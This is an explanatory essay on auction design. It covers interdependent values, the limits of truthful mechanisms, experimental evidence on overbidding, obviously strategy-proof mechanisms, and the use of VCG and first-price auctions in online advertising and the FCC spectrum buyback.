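*Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) corrects the price by charging the winner what the tract would have been worth to it if its own survey had been just good enough to win. Company 1 would have tied with a survey of 4, which would have made the tract worth 6 to both companies, so it pays 6. Its report no longer affects the price, and winning is profitable exactly when its survey is above 4, which is also when it should win.

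However, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. If company 2 reported a survey of 7 instead of 4, an honest company 1 would still win, but would pay 10.5 for a tract worth 10. It would do better to understate its survey and lose. The auction is therefore only ex post truthful. Ausubel and Milgrom note that no efficient mechanism can do better when values depend on rivals' information.

The auctioneer does not need to know how the surveys affect the values. In Dasgupta and Maskin's auction, each company's bid depends on the other's value. Here company 1 would offer 6 plus half of company 2's value, and company 2 would offer 3 plus half of company 1's. The only values that fit both bids are 10 for company 1 and 8 for company 2. Company 1 wins and pays 6, because if its value were 6, company 2 would offer the same amount (3 + 6/2 = 6).

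With two bidders, an ordinary second-price auction can also be efficient, but with three it can fail. Dasgupta and Maskin give an example in which a third bidder's information determines which of the other two values the item more. Those two can't take that information into account in a simple bid because they don't have it. Contingent bids solve the problem, but with several items a bidder must state a value for each bundle as a function of the rivals' values for every bundle. Even a simple list of bundle values is often too long to report.

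The auction can also have equilibria other than the honest one. Chung and Ely (2019) observe that most of these are inefficient and find conditions that single out the efficient equilibrium.

### The single-crossing condition

The repair works only if, whenever bidders i and j are tied for the highest value, a small improvement in i's signal raises i's value by more than it raises j's. In the example, a better survey raises company 1's value twice as fast as company 2's.

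Dasgupta and Maskin show what goes wrong when one bidder's private information affects a rival's value more than its own. Two drillers compete for a tract, and oil sells for 4 a unit. Driller 1 has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 2 per unit, while driller 2 has a fixed cost of 2 and a cost of 1 per unit. Only driller 1 knows the quantity of oil, s. The tract is worth 2s − 1 to driller 1 and 3s − 2 to driller 2, so driller 1 should get it if s is between 1/2 and 1, and driller 2 should get it if s is greater than 1.

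With 1.5 units in the ground, drilling is worth 2 to driller 1. To make driller 1 report this truthfully and give up the tract, the auctioneer must pay it at least 2 more than it would pay for a report of 0.8. But with 0.8 units, drilling is worth only 0.6 to driller 1, so it would claim 1.5 and take the extra 2. No payment rule makes driller 1 report truthfully in both cases, because the tract is worth more to it when the quantity is higher, but efficiency then requires it to give up the tract.

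### Information that does not fit into one number

Even single crossing is not enough when a bidder knows several things that matter in different ways. In another of Dasgupta and Maskin's examples, each driller knows its own drilling cost and the quantity of oil in one half of the tract. Oil sells for 1 per unit. The winner gets all the oil, so the driller with the lower cost should win.

Driller 1 cares only about its quantity minus its cost, so it behaves the same way with 5 units and a cost of 2 as with 8 units and a cost of 5. If driller 2's cost is 3, driller 1 should win in the first case and lose in the second, but no auction can distinguish the two. Dasgupta and Maskin's auction can still do as well as the incentives allow by giving the tract to the driller with the higher expected value, given each driller's quantity minus cost. This requires that a single number summarise all the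 information a bidder has that matters to that bidder, and that the resulting values satisfy single crossing.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) generalize this example in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*. Their theorem applies even if honesty has to be the best reply only on average. An efficient mechanism exists only if each bidder trades off the parts of their information at the same rate as society does. In the example, one more unit of oil makes up for one more unit of cost to driller 1, but it doesn't affect which driller should be chosen, since either would get the oil. When signals have several dimensions, the rates match only in special cases, such as private values. With one-dimensional signals, the condition reduces to a form of monotonicity, which many ordinary auctions satisfy.

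Bikhchandani notes that the theorem also assumes the bidders' signals are independent. When signals are correlated, the auctioneer may be able to check one bidder's report against another's. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that a method by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean can use such checks to restore full efficiency even when single crossing fails, at least for one-dimensional signals.

Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation*, go further. They ask which decision rules, efficient or not, can be ex post truthful, and find that only constant rules can, meaning rules that choose the same outcome whatever anyone reports. Each premise matters:

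- **Several dimensions.** With one-dimensional signals and single crossing, Dasgupta and Maskin's auction is ex post truthful and efficient.
- **Interdependent values.** With private values, VCG works however complicated the bidders' information is.
- **Generic values.** The result covers almost all value functions but allows exceptions. Ordinary auctions can be among them, because a losing bidder doesn't care which rival wins. Bikhchandani constructed ex post truthful rules for sales of private goods that do respond to the bids.
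- **No lotteries.** The theorem doesn't cover rules that choose outcomes at random.
- **Honesty whatever the others know.** *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) requires only that a strategy be best given what the mechanism reveals, and gives an example that escapes the impossibility.

The 2001 theorem is therefore the more serious obstacle for an auctioneer selling one tract. It rules out full efficiency but not auctions that come close to it.

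Interdependence can also hurt the seller. When a tract is worth about the same to everyone, the winner learns that the rivals' surveys were less encouraging. Bidders allow for this winner's curse by bidding less. If one bidder is known to value the tract slightly more than the others, the others bid even more cautiously, since they would beat that bidder only when the tract is worth little. The favoured bidder can then bid aggressively with little risk, which makes the others more cautious still. Ausubel and Milgrom cite models by Paul Milgrom and Paul Klemperer in which this process can push the revenue of a second-price auction close to zero.

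Dasgupta and Maskin consider interdependent values the usual case in practice, but they argue from examples and do not measure how common such values are. Power plant sales are another example, because each bidder has its own forecast of electricity prices and would want to see the others'. How much this matters in a given sale depends on how much a rival's forecast would change a bidder's estimate of the plant's value.

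### Sand on Monday and sand on Tuesday

Rothkopf takes an example from the computer scientist Adam Juda. Alice needs one ton of sand before Wednesday and values it at $1,000. Bob will sell one ton in a second-price auction on Monday and another on Tuesday. If Bob held only one of these auctions, Alice would do best to bid $1,000. Because he is holding both, her best bid on Monday depends on how much competition she expects on Tuesday.

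Suppose she expects the highest rival bid on Tuesday to be $100 or $900, with equal probability. Waiting would gain her $900 or $100, an average of $500. She should buy on Monday only if she can gain more than that, so her best bid on Monday is $500. If she expected no rivals on Tuesday, she would bid nothing on Monday, and if she expected to be outbid, she would bid the full $1,000.

The sand can then go to the wrong people. Suppose Carol, who needs her sand on Monday, values a ton at $600, and Tuesday's rival turns out to value one at $900. Carol wins on Monday and Alice on Tuesday, for a total value of $1,600. If Alice had won on Monday and the rival on Tuesday, the total would have been $1,900.

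If Bob could collect everyone's bids for both tons at once, he could run VCG across the two days, and Alice would report that either ton was worth $1,000 to her. But Tuesday's buyers may not know on Monday that they will need sand, and the two tons may belong to different sellers.

Juda and David Parkes proposed in 2006 that sellers auction options instead of goods. An option gives the winner the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a set price. Alice tells a software agent her value and her deadline, and the agent bids $1,000 on Monday. It outbids Carol and wins an option to buy at $600, which it holds until Tuesday's auction ends. If Tuesday's rival bids $100, Alice could have paid less by waiting, so the option's price falls to $100. If the rival bids $900, the price stays at $600. Alice no longer has to guess what will happen on Tuesday, and telling her agent the truth is a dominant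 strategy.

The scheme moves some of the risk to the sellers, who must wait for their money and may receive less than Monday's bids suggested. It also doesn't guarantee efficiency. Alice now always gets Monday's sand, which is efficient if Tuesday's rival values a ton at $900, for a total value of $1,900, but not if the rival values it at $100, for a total of $1,100. The average is $1,500, whereas the total was $1,600 in both cases when Alice lowered her bid to $500. Honest bidding across a sequence of sales can therefore produce less value than well-informed shading.

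Rothkopf thinks this problem will often be serious, because economically important auctions tend not to be isolated events. He doesn't count how many are repeated, but governments sell spectrum in successive rounds, and websites sell advertising space continuously. The problem is smaller when a bidder can't wait or when later sales offer something quite different. A second-price auction for a unique painting is closer to the isolated sale that the theory assumes than an auction for a ton of sand.

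## Whether bidders see that honesty is best, and dare to be honest

Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction for a single painting, which raises few of the problems that come with budgets, shared information and later sales. But this means only that no other bid ever does better, and another bid may do just as well. Bidders may also not realise that honesty is best, and those who do may not want anyone to learn what the painting is worth to them.

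### Bids that do no worse than honest ones

In Rothkopf's earlier example, bidder 1's value is between 0 and 10 and bidder 2's is between 5 and 10, so a tiny cost of bidding keeps bidder 1 out when its value is below 5. Bidder 1 may stay out even when bidding is free. If its value is 3 and its rival is honest, it is certain to lose, so it does equally well by bidding 3, bidding 0 or not bidding.

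If bidder 1 bids only when it can win, it still gains 0.42 on average, but the seller's average revenue drops by 1.25, all of which goes to bidder 2.

This auction also has a worse equilibrium. If bidder 2 always bids 10 and bidder 1 never bids, neither can gain by changing its bid, because bidder 1 could win only by paying 10, which is more than the item is worth to it. The seller earns nothing, and the item sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

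Ascending auctions have the same weakness, but auctions in which winners pay their own bids do not. A reserve price of 5 would solve the problem here and raise average revenue to 5.83, but the seller would have to know that bidder 2's value is never below 5. Rothkopf doubts that sellers usually know this much, because bidders tend to understand their own business better than the seller does.

### Bidding more than the item is worth

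Laboratory participants usually bid too high in sealed-bid second-price auctions. In *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987) told each participant exactly what the item was worth to them and compared this format with a clock auction. In the clock auction, participants dropped out permanently as the price rose, and the last one left paid the price at which the previous one had quit. Honest bidding gives the same winner and the same price in both formats. After a brief period of learning, prices in the clock auctions matched this prediction, but prices in the sealed-bid auctions stayed above it.

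The experiment had only two groups in each format, but the overbidding reappeared in later work. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran second-price auctions with business and economics students at the University of Houston. Values ranged from $0 to $28.30, and participants kept their profits. In the table, a bid counts as honest if it was within five cents of the bidder's value.

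| Number of bidders | Bid below value | Bid honestly | Bid above value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 32.5% | 57.9% |

Participants adjusted their bids in the right direction when the price rule changed. When winners paid their own bids, about 90% of bids were below value. When winners paid the third-highest bid, where theory recommends bidding above value, more than 80% were above it. But participants missed the exact best bid in the second-price auction, where it is simply the bidder's own value.

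Overbidding is tempting because most of the time it seems to improve the chance of winning at no cost. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 and bids 11. If the best rival bid is 8, the bidder wins and pays 8, as with an honest bid. If it is 12, the bidder loses with either bid. The extra 1 matters only if the best rival bid is between 10 and 11, and then the bidder wins but pays more than the item is worth to them.

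Experience does little to correct this impression. In Kagel and Levin's auctions, winners lost money about a quarter of the time, so with five bidders, each lost money in only about 5% of auctions. Just two of 21 participants settled into bidding exactly their value for at least the last five rounds.

Spite is another possible motive, because a bidder who expects to lose can make the winner pay more. Andreoni, Che and Kim (2006) varied what bidders knew about their rivals in second-price auctions and found evidence bearing on this motive. Spite does not explain Kagel and Levin's results well, because their participants overbid by about the same amount whether their values were high or low. Spiteful overbidding should appear mainly among bidders who are unlikely to win.

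Overbidding does limited damage in a sale of one item. Participants overbid by roughly a dollar on average. If every bidder overbid by the same dollar, the item would still go to the person who valued it most, and the seller would earn a dollar more. But participants overbid by different amounts, so someone who valued the item less could sometimes win.

### When honesty is obvious

Bidders in clock and sealed-bid auctions must make the same decision, the highest price they are willing to pay, yet they do better in the clock auction. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explains this formally. Ordinary dominance compares honesty with another strategy separately for each thing rivals might do. Li's stricter condition compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of the alternative.

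Let S be a bidder's strategy and S′ any other. Let I be any moment at which the two first call for different actions, described by everything the bidder knows at that moment. S is obviously dominant if, for every S′ and every such I,

best possible payoff from S′ after I ≤ worst possible payoff from S after I.

The best and worst cases range over all the rivals' strategies and chance events that could have led to I. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if it has an equilibrium in which everyone's strategy is obviously dominant.

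Suppose a bidder in an ascending clock auction values the item at 10 and the price has reached 7. Staying in with a plan to quit at 10 gives at least 0, so it is never worse than quitting now, which gives 0. Once the price is above 10, quitting still gives 0, while staying gives at most 0 because winning would mean a loss, so the bidder never has to consider what rivals are thinking.

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, a bidder who values the item at 10 must choose between bidding, say, 10 and 11 without knowing the price. A bid of 11 might win the item for 2, a gain of 8, while a bid of 10 might lose and gain nothing. Honesty is not obviously dominant, because the best result of bidding 11 is better than the worst result of bidding 10. To see that honesty is dominant, the bidder must notice that whenever 11 would win at 2, so would 10. Li proves that a bidder who knows the possible results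 of each strategy, but can't compare them case by case, can recognise a dominant strategy exactly when it is obviously dominant.

Li's condition also protects against some kinds of cheating. If an auctioneer invents rivals to push up the price in a clock auction, a bidder's best response is still to quit at their value, because they can refuse any price that is too high. A bidder in a sealed-bid second-price auction cannot refuse a price raised by invented bids, so honesty stops being best. Li shows that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can achieve exactly the outcomes that an organiser can achieve with promises each participant can check from what they personally see.

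### Why VCG for several items cannot be obvious

Li proves that when each participant can only win or lose, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a clock auction, though different bidders may face different prices. Another of his results is an obstacle to extending this to VCG sales of several items. He shows that in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, no group of participants can all strictly gain by changing their behaviour together without paying one another.

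VCG fails this test because the two bidders in the earlier sale of two identical items both gain if they hide their demand for a second one. When bidders can have such values, no format, including clinching auctions, can produce the VCG outcome in obviously dominant strategies. Sophie Bade and Yannai Gonczarowski found that sometimes no obviously strategy-proof mechanism is fully efficient, even when a bundle is worth exactly the sum of its items.

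Posted prices do meet the condition, because a buyer only has to pick the best bundle at fixed prices. When values are independent and the seller knows their distributions, posted prices guarantee at least half the expected optimum, so the seller need give up at most half of it for this kind of simplicity.

### Testing the explanation

Li tested the idea on 144 participants at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of a sealed-bid second-price auction, and the other half played ten rounds of a clock auction. Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar version of its auction, in which the highest bidder won only if they beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3. The winner paid the second-highest bid plus that amount. The table shows the average error in the price, in dollars, measured as the gap between the second-highest bid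 and the second-highest value.

| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | 8.04 | 3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | 4.99 | 1.77 |
| Unfamiliar | 1–5 | 3.99 | 1.83 |
| Unfamiliar | 6–10 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

If everyone had bid honestly, the winner of a standard auction would have made an average profit of about $4, which is less than the typical error under sealed bids.

The difference also appeared without any bidding. Groups of four people received cash prizes of known value, one each, in a random order of priority. When they picked from the remaining prizes in turn, in 7% of games someone got a different prize from the one honest choices would have given them. When they submitted ranked lists in advance and a computer picked for them, this happened in 36% of games, although listing the prizes from largest to smallest was a dominant strategy. The gap remained when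 404 people played only one game each for higher stakes, with prizes of up to $15. The figures were then 8% and 40%.

The auction results are weaker evidence for Li's explanation than they look, because his two formats differ in several ways. Participants in the clock auction decided step by step, but they also watched the price rise and saw how many rivals were left. Experimenters in Berlin later repeated both formats and added three intermediate ones. In one of these, participants submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock carry them out. Honesty is not obviously dominant in that format, yet after the first few rounds it closed about half the gap in errors between the sealed bid and the clock. Bidding live, the feature that makes honesty obviously dominant, closed only about another eighth, which could be due to chance. Seeing rivals drop out accounted for the rest.

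In the opening rounds, though, live clocks did clearly better than any sealed-bid format. Li's condition may therefore matter most to people who bid once, while those who bid often also learn from what the screen shows them. *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction*, a page in EconPort's online economics handbook, explains that a bidder who stays in a clock auction beyond their value can see the loss coming and still quit. Some of this learning carries over to second-price auctions. Ronald Harstad reported in *Dominant Strategy Adoption, Efficiency, and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules* that participants who had first bid in ascending auctions bid more honestly in second-price ones, whereas those with experience of second-price auctions alone still overbid substantially.

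### Honesty in auctions of several units

The general VCG auction is harder to understand than the sale of one item. In 1993, Barry Nalebuff and Jeremy Bulow told the FCC that even doctoral students had trouble following a description of the version for several units. Kagel and Levin (2006), in *Implementing Efficient Multi-Object Auction Institutions*, tested that version with students at Ohio State. Four bidders competed for two or three identical units, and each had values for up to two units, ranging from $0 to $7.50. The experiment compared three formats:

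- sealed bids with VCG prices;
- a clinching auction that showed participants when rivals dropped out and when they themselves had won a unit;
- the same clinching auction with all of this information hidden until the end.

Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in the sealed-bid auction and the auction with hidden information, but not in the open clinching auction. Yet bids were closest to honest in the open clinching auction, and its allocations were significantly more efficient than those of the other two. Kagel and Levin attribute this to feedback. Participants who stay in above their value to win another unit can see that winning it would bring a loss, and they always take a loss when they do win it.

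Two other experiments support part of this result. Dirk Engelmann and Veronika Grimm also found that the clinching auction did better than sealed bids. Alejandro Manelli, Martin Sefton and Benjamin Wilner found that people bid more honestly in the clinching auction, but found no difference in efficiency. An auctioneer may therefore get inexperienced bidders to bid more honestly by using a format with a weaker guarantee, provided that they can see how it works.

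These experiments are weaker evidence about companies with specialist advisers. Li's instructions deliberately gave no advice on how to bid, whereas a regulator could explain that honesty is best. Li points out that bidders who don't understand a mechanism have good reason to doubt such assurances, and that Google's advertising material once seemed to suggest, falsely, that its next-highest-bid rule made honesty best. But he considers his own condition too demanding when the participants are expert strategists and a trusted third party will thoroughly audit the auction.

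### What other people do with a revealed value

An expert bidder may understand that honest bidding gets the best result in the auction and still decide against it. Rothkopf describes a contractor bidding for a large government construction project in a second-price auction with public bids. The contractor's true cost is $100 million and the next-lowest bid is $150 million, so the government pays the contractor $150 million. But the contractor also has to deal with banks, unions, licensing boards and other construction companies, who now know that it has $50 million to spare. It would have been better off with a higher bid, which would have made the margin look smaller.

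Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, argue that such reasons to hide true values, together with the fear of cheating, help explain why organisers rarely use second-price auctions. They show that if third parties capture a fraction of the gain the bids reveal, bidders raise their bids by, on average, the whole captured amount, so the organiser ends up paying it.

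Suppose two contractors have independent costs, each equally likely to be anywhere between $100 million and $200 million, and third parties take a fifth of the difference between the price and the winner's bid. Raising a bid by $1 million saves the winner $200,000 but increases the risk of losing a profitable job. The two effects balance when each contractor bids its cost plus a sixth of the difference between that cost and $200 million. The table gives the results, in millions of dollars, when the costs are 100 and 150.

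| | Honest bids | Shaded bids |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's bid | 100 | 116.7 |
| Rival's bid | 150 | 158.3 |
| Government pays | 150 | 158.3 |
| Third parties take | 10 | 8.3 |
| Winner's profit | 40 | 50 |

With shaded bids, the government pays 8.3 more, which is exactly what the third parties take, and the contractor earns what it would have earned if nobody had known its cost. For other costs, the government's extra payment and the third parties' take match only on average. The cheaper contractor still wins because both shade in the same way. But the right amount of shading depends on what rivals' costs are likely to be, so bidders again have to study their competitors, which a dominant strategy was supposed to make unnecessary.

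Public bids can also cause political trouble, as they did for New Zealand's government when it published the gaps between what winners bid and what they paid. Rothkopf adds that bidders who expect politicians to act on a large gap may change their bids in advance.

An auctioneer can hide the winner's value by using an ascending auction, or a descending one when buying. If the government lowers its offer until the rival quits at $150 million, nobody learns whether the winner would have accepted $149 million or $100 million. Cryptographic protocols are designed to give sealed bids the same privacy, but they remain largely untried in commercial sales.

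### Maximum bids on websites

Millions of people nevertheless give a website a maximum bid. Ausubel and Milgrom note that eBay bidders commonly let the site bid for them up to a maximum they enter, which comes close to a second-price auction. Ordinary buyers are thus willing to give software a limit, but the limit may not be honest. A bidder can usually raise it later, so the first figure may be well below what the item is worth to them.

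These buyers also have less reason for secrecy than the contractor. The site shows the current price instead of the leader's maximum, and a buyer, unlike the contractor, doesn't have to negotiate with a union after winning. The secrecy objection is therefore much stronger for a public tender with published bids than for an online auction of household goods.

Advertisers on search engines don't see their rivals' bids, but the platform does, and it will sell to the same advertisers again tomorrow. If an advertiser bids 10 for a click and usually pays 4, the platform could raise that advertiser's minimum price to 9. An advertiser who expects this has a reason to bid less than 10 today, even if the platform charges exact VCG prices.

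## Where VCG is used and what is used instead

Rothkopf wrote in 2007 that he knew of nobody who had run a general VCG process in real commerce. He excluded two special cases, the second-price auction of a single item and the sale of identical items at a market-clearing price. Online advertising had provided a counterexample by 2014, when Varian and Harris, who both worked at Google, reported that Facebook sold its ads through a VCG auction and that Google had adopted something close to one for ads matched to the text of a web page.

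### How VCG prices advertising slots

Suppose a page has two ad slots. The upper slot gets 100 clicks a day and the lower one 60, whichever ads fill them. Advertisers A, B and C value a click at 10, 8 and 5. Total value is highest when A gets the upper slot and B the lower.

If A stayed out, B would move up and C would take the lower slot, for a total value of 8 × 100 + 5 × 60 = 1,100. With A in, B gets 8 × 60 = 480 and C gets nothing, so A pays 1,100 − 480 = 620 a day, or 6.20 per click. B keeps C out of a slot worth 5 × 60 = 300 to C, so B pays 300 a day, or 5 per click.

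The generalised second-price rule charges each winner the next-highest bid for every click. If everyone bids honestly, A pays 8 per click and gains 200 a day. If A bid 7 instead, it would drop to the lower slot, pay 5 per click and gain 300 a day. Under VCG, the same bid would cut A's daily gain from 380 to 300.

| | VCG, honest bids | Generalised second-price, honest bids | Generalised second-price, B bids 6.20 |
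|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 620 | 800 | 620 |
| B pays | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Revenue | 920 | 1,100 | 920 |

Varian and Harris expect advertisers to adjust their bids until none of them would prefer another slot at its current price. If C bids 5, any price from 6.20 to 7 for the upper slot meets this condition. Below 6.20, B would prefer the upper slot, and above 7, A would prefer the lower one. The two rules raise the same revenue only if bids settle at the bottom of this range.

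If both slots got the same number of clicks, either rule would charge both winners the highest losing bid, which is the market-clearing price that Rothkopf excluded. An ad auction is more general because its slots differ, but it is still far simpler than the package auctions he had in mind.

The platform can charge VCG prices without forecasting clicks. It can charge A 8 for each click on the upper slot, because B would otherwise have received it, and credit A 3 for each click on the lower slot. A gets the credit because its presence puts B in the lower slot instead of C, and B values a click at 8 while C values it at 5. With 100 clicks on the upper slot and 60 on the lower, A owes 100 × 8 − 60 × 3 = 620 for the day.

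### Google's two attempts

Google introduced its generalised second-price auction in February 2002. A few months later the auction's main designer, the engineer Eric Veach, devised a truthful alternative, which Varian recognised as VCG. Google considered switching that summer but shelved the idea because the existing auction was growing fast and needed the engineers' attention, VCG was harder to explain to advertisers, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids.

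The example shows why the last reason mattered. Under the old rule, B might bid 6.20 even though its honest bid is 8. If Google had switched to VCG and B had not changed its bid, A's payment would have dropped from 620 to 548.

Google returned to VCG in 2012 for ads matched to page text, partly because it had begun to vary how it displayed them, and the old rule made it hard to decide when to enlarge an ad and what to charge for it. If one ad is much more relevant than the others, enlarging it and showing it alone can attract more clicks than showing several. Suppose the relevant advertiser values a click at 5 and would get 40 clicks in the normal layout or 80 alone. Three others each value a click at 2 and would each get 10 clicks beside it or 20 without it. Showing the relevant ad alone creates a value of 400, compared with 260 in the normal layout. VCG charges the relevant advertiser 120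 in total, which is the value the other three would have received if it had been absent.

Honest bidding also suited ads that might appear in many different places. Clicks vary little between positions in a horizontal row of ads but can vary a lot in a vertical list, so the best bid under the old rule depended on a layout the advertiser couldn't foresee. An advertiser who uses one bid for many related searches may also get a different position each time. Under VCG, that advertiser can bid its average value per click.

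The new system went live in late 2012. Varian and Harris describe it as "reasonably close" to a pure Vickrey auction and mention many special cases that complicated the design. They thought it was working well but published no figures on revenue or efficiency, so their article is good evidence that a large company ran such an auction but weaker evidence of how much the company gained.

### Why display advertising moved to first-price auctions

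Google chose VCG partly because its text-matched ads also competed in exchanges for display ads, the banners and pictures on web pages. The exchanges mostly used second-price auctions, so advertisers could bid their true value in both places. Within a few years, however, the exchanges changed their auction rule.

The second-price rule worked badly when one auction fed into another. *Google joins rest of major exchanges in move to first-price auction* (Blustein, 2019) describes how Google Ad Manager, which publishers use to sell advertising space, ran two auctions in a row. Approved buyers bid in a second-price auction. The winning price then competed in a first-price auction against offers from other exchanges and the publisher's own advertising deals.

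Suppose two buyers bid 10 and 4 in one exchange's second-price auction, and another exchange offers the publisher 6. If the first exchange passes on only the price of 4, it loses, even though its top bidder would have paid more than 6. This kind of competition between exchanges became common from about 2015, when publishers began inviting several exchanges to bid at once, a practice known as header bidding. It put exchanges that passed on second prices at a disadvantage to those that passed on full bids.

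Google's exchange could avoid this problem with its "last look", which let it win by paying a penny more than the highest rival offer, according to AdExchanger's *Google's First Price Auction Switch Is Making Header Bidding Partners Win More*. In the example, its buyer would win for 6.01. The last look helped Google's buyers but gave competing exchanges reason to distrust the process.

Sellers and buyers also distrusted the prices. AdExchanger's *Google Switches To First Price Auction* describes sellers who saw a large gap between what buyers bid and what they paid, and used "auction games" to recover some of it. Buyers couldn't tell how much of their money reached the publisher and how much went to hidden fees. This is the credibility problem that Akbarpour and Li found in second-price auctions. Charging winners their own bids avoids it.

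By September 2017, the exchanges AppNexus, Index Exchange and OpenX were leading tests of first-price auctions, according to PPC Land's *First price*. Google announced its own move to first-price auctions in March 2019. It said in *Simplifying programmatic* that the existing system's complexity made ad space hard to value and the market less transparent. Google finished the change within about a year, according to its *Unified first price auction best practices*.

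Since the switch, buyers have had to estimate how far below their value to bid, which they leave to software. After each auction, Google tells them the lowest bid that would have won. A program that takes part in a very large number of similar auctions can learn from this feedback, so shading bids takes a display advertiser much less effort than it takes a company bidding once for a licence.

### Which auctions the companies run now

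Google Ad Manager still uses first-price auctions in 2026. In an example from Google's *Auction model*, a $5 bid with a 50% chance of producing a view that the advertiser pays for beats a $10 bid with a 10% chance, because it is worth an average of $2.50 to the publisher versus $1, before Google's share. If the view occurs, the winning advertiser pays the full $5.

Google is less explicit about its other display auctions. AdSense, its service for placing ads on websites, kept the second-price rule in 2019, as AdExchanger's *Google Is Moving To First Price But Big Questions Remain* reported. In *About the ad auction*, Google now promises only that an AdSense winner never pays more than its bid, which is true of first-price, second-price and VCG auctions. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes an internal auction that determines which ads Google enters in outside auctions,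 their order and their cost. It gives no pricing formula, so it doesn't show whether Google still uses its VCG-like system of 2012.

Meta, formerly Facebook, explains how it picks auction winners in more detail than how it sets what they pay. Its *Bidding Overview* describes an "effective bid" that combines the advertiser's bid and bidding strategy with the probability of the result the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. This is compatible with VCG pricing but doesn't imply it. The statement by Varian and Harris is more direct evidence of VCG pricing, but it dates from 2014.

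### Which obstacles matter less for ads

Several obstacles to VCG are mild in ad auctions. An advertiser reports one value per click instead of a value for every bundle, and in the simplest case the platform finds the best allocation by sorting the bids. The slots are substitutes, so VCG prices are in the core. The auctions also repeat constantly, so advertisers can learn from their results and lose little from any single mistake.

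But repeating the auction lets the platform use past bids to raise its minimum prices, and many advertisers have budgets. Varian and Harris add that VCG gives advertisers a reason to be honest but does not give one to the publishers who supply the space, citing the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. They also assume that a click is worth the same wherever the ad appears, which they consider a good approximation in practice.

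Another difficulty is that one advertiser's bid can contain information that matters to others. *Auction Research Evolving* (Milgrom, 2021) describes companies that use personal data to bid for particular viewers, and brand advertisers that buy large numbers of views without such data. If the auction offers each viewer to the data-driven bidders first, the brand advertisers get the viewers those bidders rejected.

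Milgrom and two students, Nick Arnosti and Marissa Beck, proposed a remedy in 2016. The highest data-driven bidder wins only if its bid is more than a fixed multiple of the next one, and it pays that multiple of the next bid. With a multiple of 2, a bid of 10 against 4 wins and pays 8, while a bid of 10 against 6 loses and the brand advertiser gets the viewer. In their model, qualities that make a viewer valuable to everyone, such as a high income, raise all the bids in proportion. The ratio between the bids stays the same, so the brand advertiser gets its share of valuable viewers. Bidding honestly is still a dominant strategy, and under one assumption about how values vary, the best multiple achieves at least 94.8% of the possible value. Milgrom says the industry has since moved on to other problems.

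### Buying back television channels

In the US incentive auction of 2016–17, the FCC used VCG only for the assignment stage, where the stakes were small. Other large spectrum sales have used core-selecting prices. The FCC also had to buy spectrum from television stations before it could sell any to mobile carriers, and it used a clock auction to do so. *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2020) explains that auction. Milgrom and Segal were on the team that advised the FCC on the design.

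The FCC paid about $10.1 billion for stations' broadcasting rights. All but 175 of the 2,990 stations in the United States and Canada stayed on the air, and those on the channels being cleared had to move to the remaining channels. Fitting the stations into those channels is called the repacking problem. More than a million constraints limited which channels a station could use or kept nearby stations off the same or adjacent channels. Milgrom compares the problem to colouring a map of dots, where each dot is a station and a line joins any two stations that would interfere on the same channel. The dots must be coloured with a limited number of colours so that no line joins two of the same colour. No known algorithm can do this quickly in every case.

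To use VCG, the FCC would have had to find the highest total value of stations that could stay on the air, and each payment would have been the difference between two such totals. With 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one total is 20 times the value of an average station, so even a very good approximation would have produced meaningless prices.

The FCC used a descending clock auction instead, offering each station a high price and lowering it round by round. A station could refuse a lower offer, leave the auction and keep broadcasting on a channel the FCC assigned. Before each cut, software checked whether the station could still fit alongside those that had already left. If it couldn't, or if the software ran out of time, the station's price stopped falling. Stations still in the auction at the end sold at their last price. The auction needed about 75,000 of these checks, and software written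 for them ran about 1,000 times faster than the best commercial programs.

Milgrom and Segal illustrate the design with three stations in a row and one available channel. Stations 1 and 3 can share the channel, but neither can share it with station 2. The FCC must therefore buy either station 2 or both of the others. Suppose the clock offers station 2 twice as much as each of the others, because station 2 interferes with two neighbours instead of one.

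| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Values of stations 1, 2 and 3 | 20, 60, 25 | 5, 60, 40 |
| VCG buys | 1 for 35 and 3 for 40 | 1 for 20 and 3 for 55 |
| VCG's total cost | 75 | 75 |
| Clock auction buys | 1 and 3 for 30 each | 2 for 80 |
| Clock auction's total cost | 60 | 80 |

In the first case, station 2 leaves when its price reaches 60. Stations 1 and 3 can no longer fit, so their prices stop at 30. The clock auction buys the same stations as VCG for 15 less. In the second case, station 3 leaves at 40, when station 2's price is 80. Station 2 can no longer fit and sells for 80, while station 1's price keeps falling until it leaves too. The clock auction takes a station worth 60 off the air, when taking off stations worth a total of 45 would have been enough, and it pays more than VCG.

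The design has several advantages over VCG. A station with one licence to sell only needs to know that its price can never rise and that it can leave whenever the price falls, so honesty is obviously dominant in Li's sense. No group of such stations can all gain by lying together, whereas under VCG stations 1 and 3 in the first case could both claim a value of zero and receive 60 each. Winners reveal only that they would accept their final price. The auction can also stay within a budget by letting prices fall further. The money had to come from the mobile carriers, and the FCC three times reduced the number of channels it was trying to clear before the carriers' payments covered the cost.

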